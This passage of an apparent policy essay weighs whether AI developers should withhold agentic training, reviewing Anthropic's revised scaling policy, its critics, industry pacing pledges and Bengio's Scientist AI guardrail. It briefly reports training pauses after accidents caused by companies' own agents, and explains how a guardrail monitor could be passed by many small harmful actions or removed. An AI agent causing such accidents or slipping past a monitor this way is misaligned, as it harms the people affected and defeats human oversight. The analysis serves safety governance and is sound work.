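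Anthropic also moved its most demanding security standard, meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do. It kept an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. The new version added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals and Risk Reports every three to six months.

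The old policy already had an escape clause. The clause originally covered only an extreme emergency, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The policy's second version widened it to cases where another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think the change in Anthropic's starting point is larger. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. For future models, it now starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

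Two of these conditional promises could require Anthropic to delay a model. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level can make such an argument, it will match their overall protection. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. A developer that wanted to use similar conditions for agentic training would need a much lower threshold, because agents can do serious damage long before they reach Anthropic's.

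**Karnofsky's defence.** Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, writes that the aim was never to persuade careful companies to slow down unilaterally. His main argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous either. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) adds that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing under these conditions would seem to be crying wolf.

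He also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He still accepts that pausing alone to raise the alarm could someday be the best option, but he doesn't want the company to promise it in advance.

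In the same post, Karnofsky doubted that a policy like this would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training for weeks. They paused because of accidents, not because a model had crossed a threshold, so the pauses don't contradict his prediction. But they show that a developer can accept a delay without waiting for everyone else, at least when the danger is visible and its own agents caused it.

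In GovAI's analysis, Williams and Freund say they first reacted badly to the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They would rather have a company admit its limits than retain a promise it won't honour, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also point out that relying on the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

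They still worry that a Risk Report that admits high risk and defends a release anyway won't have the effect of a real pause, which would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks may now weaken theirs without adding Anthropic's new disclosures, and that Anthropic still largely grades its own work. If the underlying problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

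The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, although he agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later. He argues that Anthropic benefited from letting people believe the commitment was firm. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its word.

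Mowshowitz's other objection also applies to withholding agentic training. He expects Anthropic to use its competitors' conduct as "a basically universal excuse to go forward", however risky that is, and says that endorsing this logic makes others less willing to make sacrifices themselves. He notes that under the old clause, Anthropic could relax its protections only if someone else was passing the threshold without them, so that its own contribution would be small. Anthropic is now willing to pass the threshold first. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. The partial pause in August probably doesn't meet that test.

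Karnofsky makes a good case against an unconditional promise, but the danger Mowshowitz describes remains. A developer that says others would release agents anyway can always find someone who would. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on the argument that its own models add little, it must describe how they compare with competitors' models. If that argument plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the Risk Report.

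A developer that makes withholding conditional could publish its estimates of leakage and the harm ratio, name the rivals it has in mind, and state what evidence would satisfy it. It should avoid requiring evidence about every competitor, because one secretive company could then block the agreement. In the example above, the condition would be that expected leakage is below 20%.

### Calls for coordinated pacing

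On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and pledged to match that commitment.

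The two companies have so far promised the step that disadvantages them least if no one else joins. Evaluators could still make joint withholding easier, because an agreement to leave out agentic training needs someone who can check whether each company has kept it.

Companies have made limited progress toward a common pace. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those measures could make each company more careful, but they don't create the joint restraint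 that lowers leakage in the example.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a powerful system that isn't an agent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe its core, a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. They would relabel the training text so that most of it records who claimed what, and have the model infer which claims are true. The model would then treat a boast or a threat as evidence about its author instead of something to imitate. Training would never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, which rules out the outcome rewards used in agentic training.

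This goes much further than leaving agentic training out of an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues think learning to imitate people may already give a model human drives, and that training on human approval makes this worse. A developer that stops after instruction tuning has done both, so their safety argument doesn't apply to its model.

The paper's central result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

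P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both invented numbers), the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, but it is hard to show that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 100 risky turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10 to the power 20,000 would make them all. But errors in a real model often share a cause, so they could be far from independent. The theorem doesn't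 assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative. They also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice.

Bengio responds to the objection that people want agents by proposing, in the near term, to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks what other companies' agents are about to do. The guardrail would estimate how much an action raises the probability of a specified harm, and block the action if the increase is too large. This could lower the harm ratio for third-party agents. For example, if builders responsible for half of the replacement use installed a guardrail that prevented 60% of the harm, a ratio of 5 would fall to 3.5, and the break-even leakage rate would rise from 20% to about 29%. However, the careless builders who most need a guardrail may not install one.

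Bengio's longer-term answer is to turn the predictor into an agent. In the interview, recorded by Wiblin in April 2026, he explained that one can use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and then choose actions based on those estimates. This is close to the loop that Ucar described in 2023, with a safety condition added. Bengio said that a modified form of the training, supported by the same kind of mathematics, would give the agent similar guarantees.

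He has not yet demonstrated this publicly. The paper, released in July, proves a conditional result about the predictor alone and leaves the safety of agents built on it for later work. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, or test its main assumptions on real models. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from Bengio's nonprofit, describes agentic extensions as current research.

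The difference between a predictor and an agent is especially important in long tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a large risk, which a developer would have to check separately. If each of 100 actions raised the odds of harm by 5% and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 130-fold, even though a guardrail that blocked only increases above 10% would have passed every action.

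LawZero has raised about $35 million, but a model as capable as those of the leading companies would cost billions. Wiblin notes that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter. Bengio also accepts that someone could deliberately remove the guardrail, so a developer that published the weights would lose much of the protection. Scientist AI gives developers a reason to fund and test non-agentic systems, but it can't yet serve as a replacement product that would keep customers from switching to other developers' agents.

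### Checking the result after release

A developer that withholds agentic training is predicting what other people will do, and it can check that prediction. It should decide before the release what to measure and what results would change its mind.

Sites that host open-weight models let uploaders name the model they started from, so the developer can search for agents built from its own. It can then run the most popular ones on long-horizon tasks and record how long each took to appear. Counting downloads instead would repeat the mistake people made with AutoGPT. The search will miss agents whose makers don't name the original model, as Cursor initially didn't with Kimi K2.5. The developer should therefore also test products it suspects are built on its model, and ask cloud providers and customers what they are seeing.

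To learn where agent-builders go, the developer can ask departing customers which model they chose and track which models popular scaffolds use by default. It should record moves to leading rivals separately from moves to open-weight agents. It should also count people who stopped using agents, or leakage will look higher than it is.

The developer should read those suppliers' new system cards and outside tests of their agents as they appear, but rely more on its own tests of the replacement agents. It should repeat its tests whenever a supplier updates its agent.

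*Incidents.* The developer should compare incidents per hour of use, but small counts make this comparison unreliable. Suppose the developer's earlier agents and the replacements did equal amounts of work and had four known incidents between them. Even if both were equally dangerous, the replacements would have three or more of the four about 31% of the time. Near misses and failures in controlled tests give more data.

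The developer can then combine the results into a monthly estimate of L × k, the harm from withholding relative to releasing a hosted agent. The thresholds here are invented:

| Estimate of L × k | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | Continue withholding |
| 0.7 to 1.1 | Continue, publish the estimate and look for better evidence |
| Above 1.1 for two months in a row | Release the safety-trained agent behind an interface |

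The middle band allows for the grey zone that Karnofsky describes, and requiring two readings prevents one bad month from reversing the decision. However, waiting for the second reading can lose some of the benefit of withholding. In the earlier example where leakage rose steadily over a year, the estimate would exceed 1.1 in months 4 and 5. A developer that then released its agent would keep a little over half of the harm reduction it had achieved by month 3. A developer that reviewed the decision only every six months would have lost all of it.

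These bands ignore the benefits lost by withholding and the chance of rare catastrophes, so a developer that has estimated those should move the thresholds before the results come in. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried that giving up fixed thresholds could let danger rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The same could happen if a developer adjusted its thresholds a little every month.

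People inside the company may also be biased. Withholding reduces revenue, so sales staff may want to find high leakage, while those who argued for withholding may want to find low leakage. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports would also suit choosing who measures leakage. They exclude organisations that have a financial interest in the company or whose income depends entirely on continuing to work with it and similar firms.

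A developer can reverse the decision quickly only if it has a tested agent ready. That means doing the agentic training internally and keeping the result secure, with the same risk of accidents during training that other developers face. If it skips that work to avoid the risk, it should expect months between crossing the threshold and having anything safe to release, and should set the threshold lower to allow for the delay.
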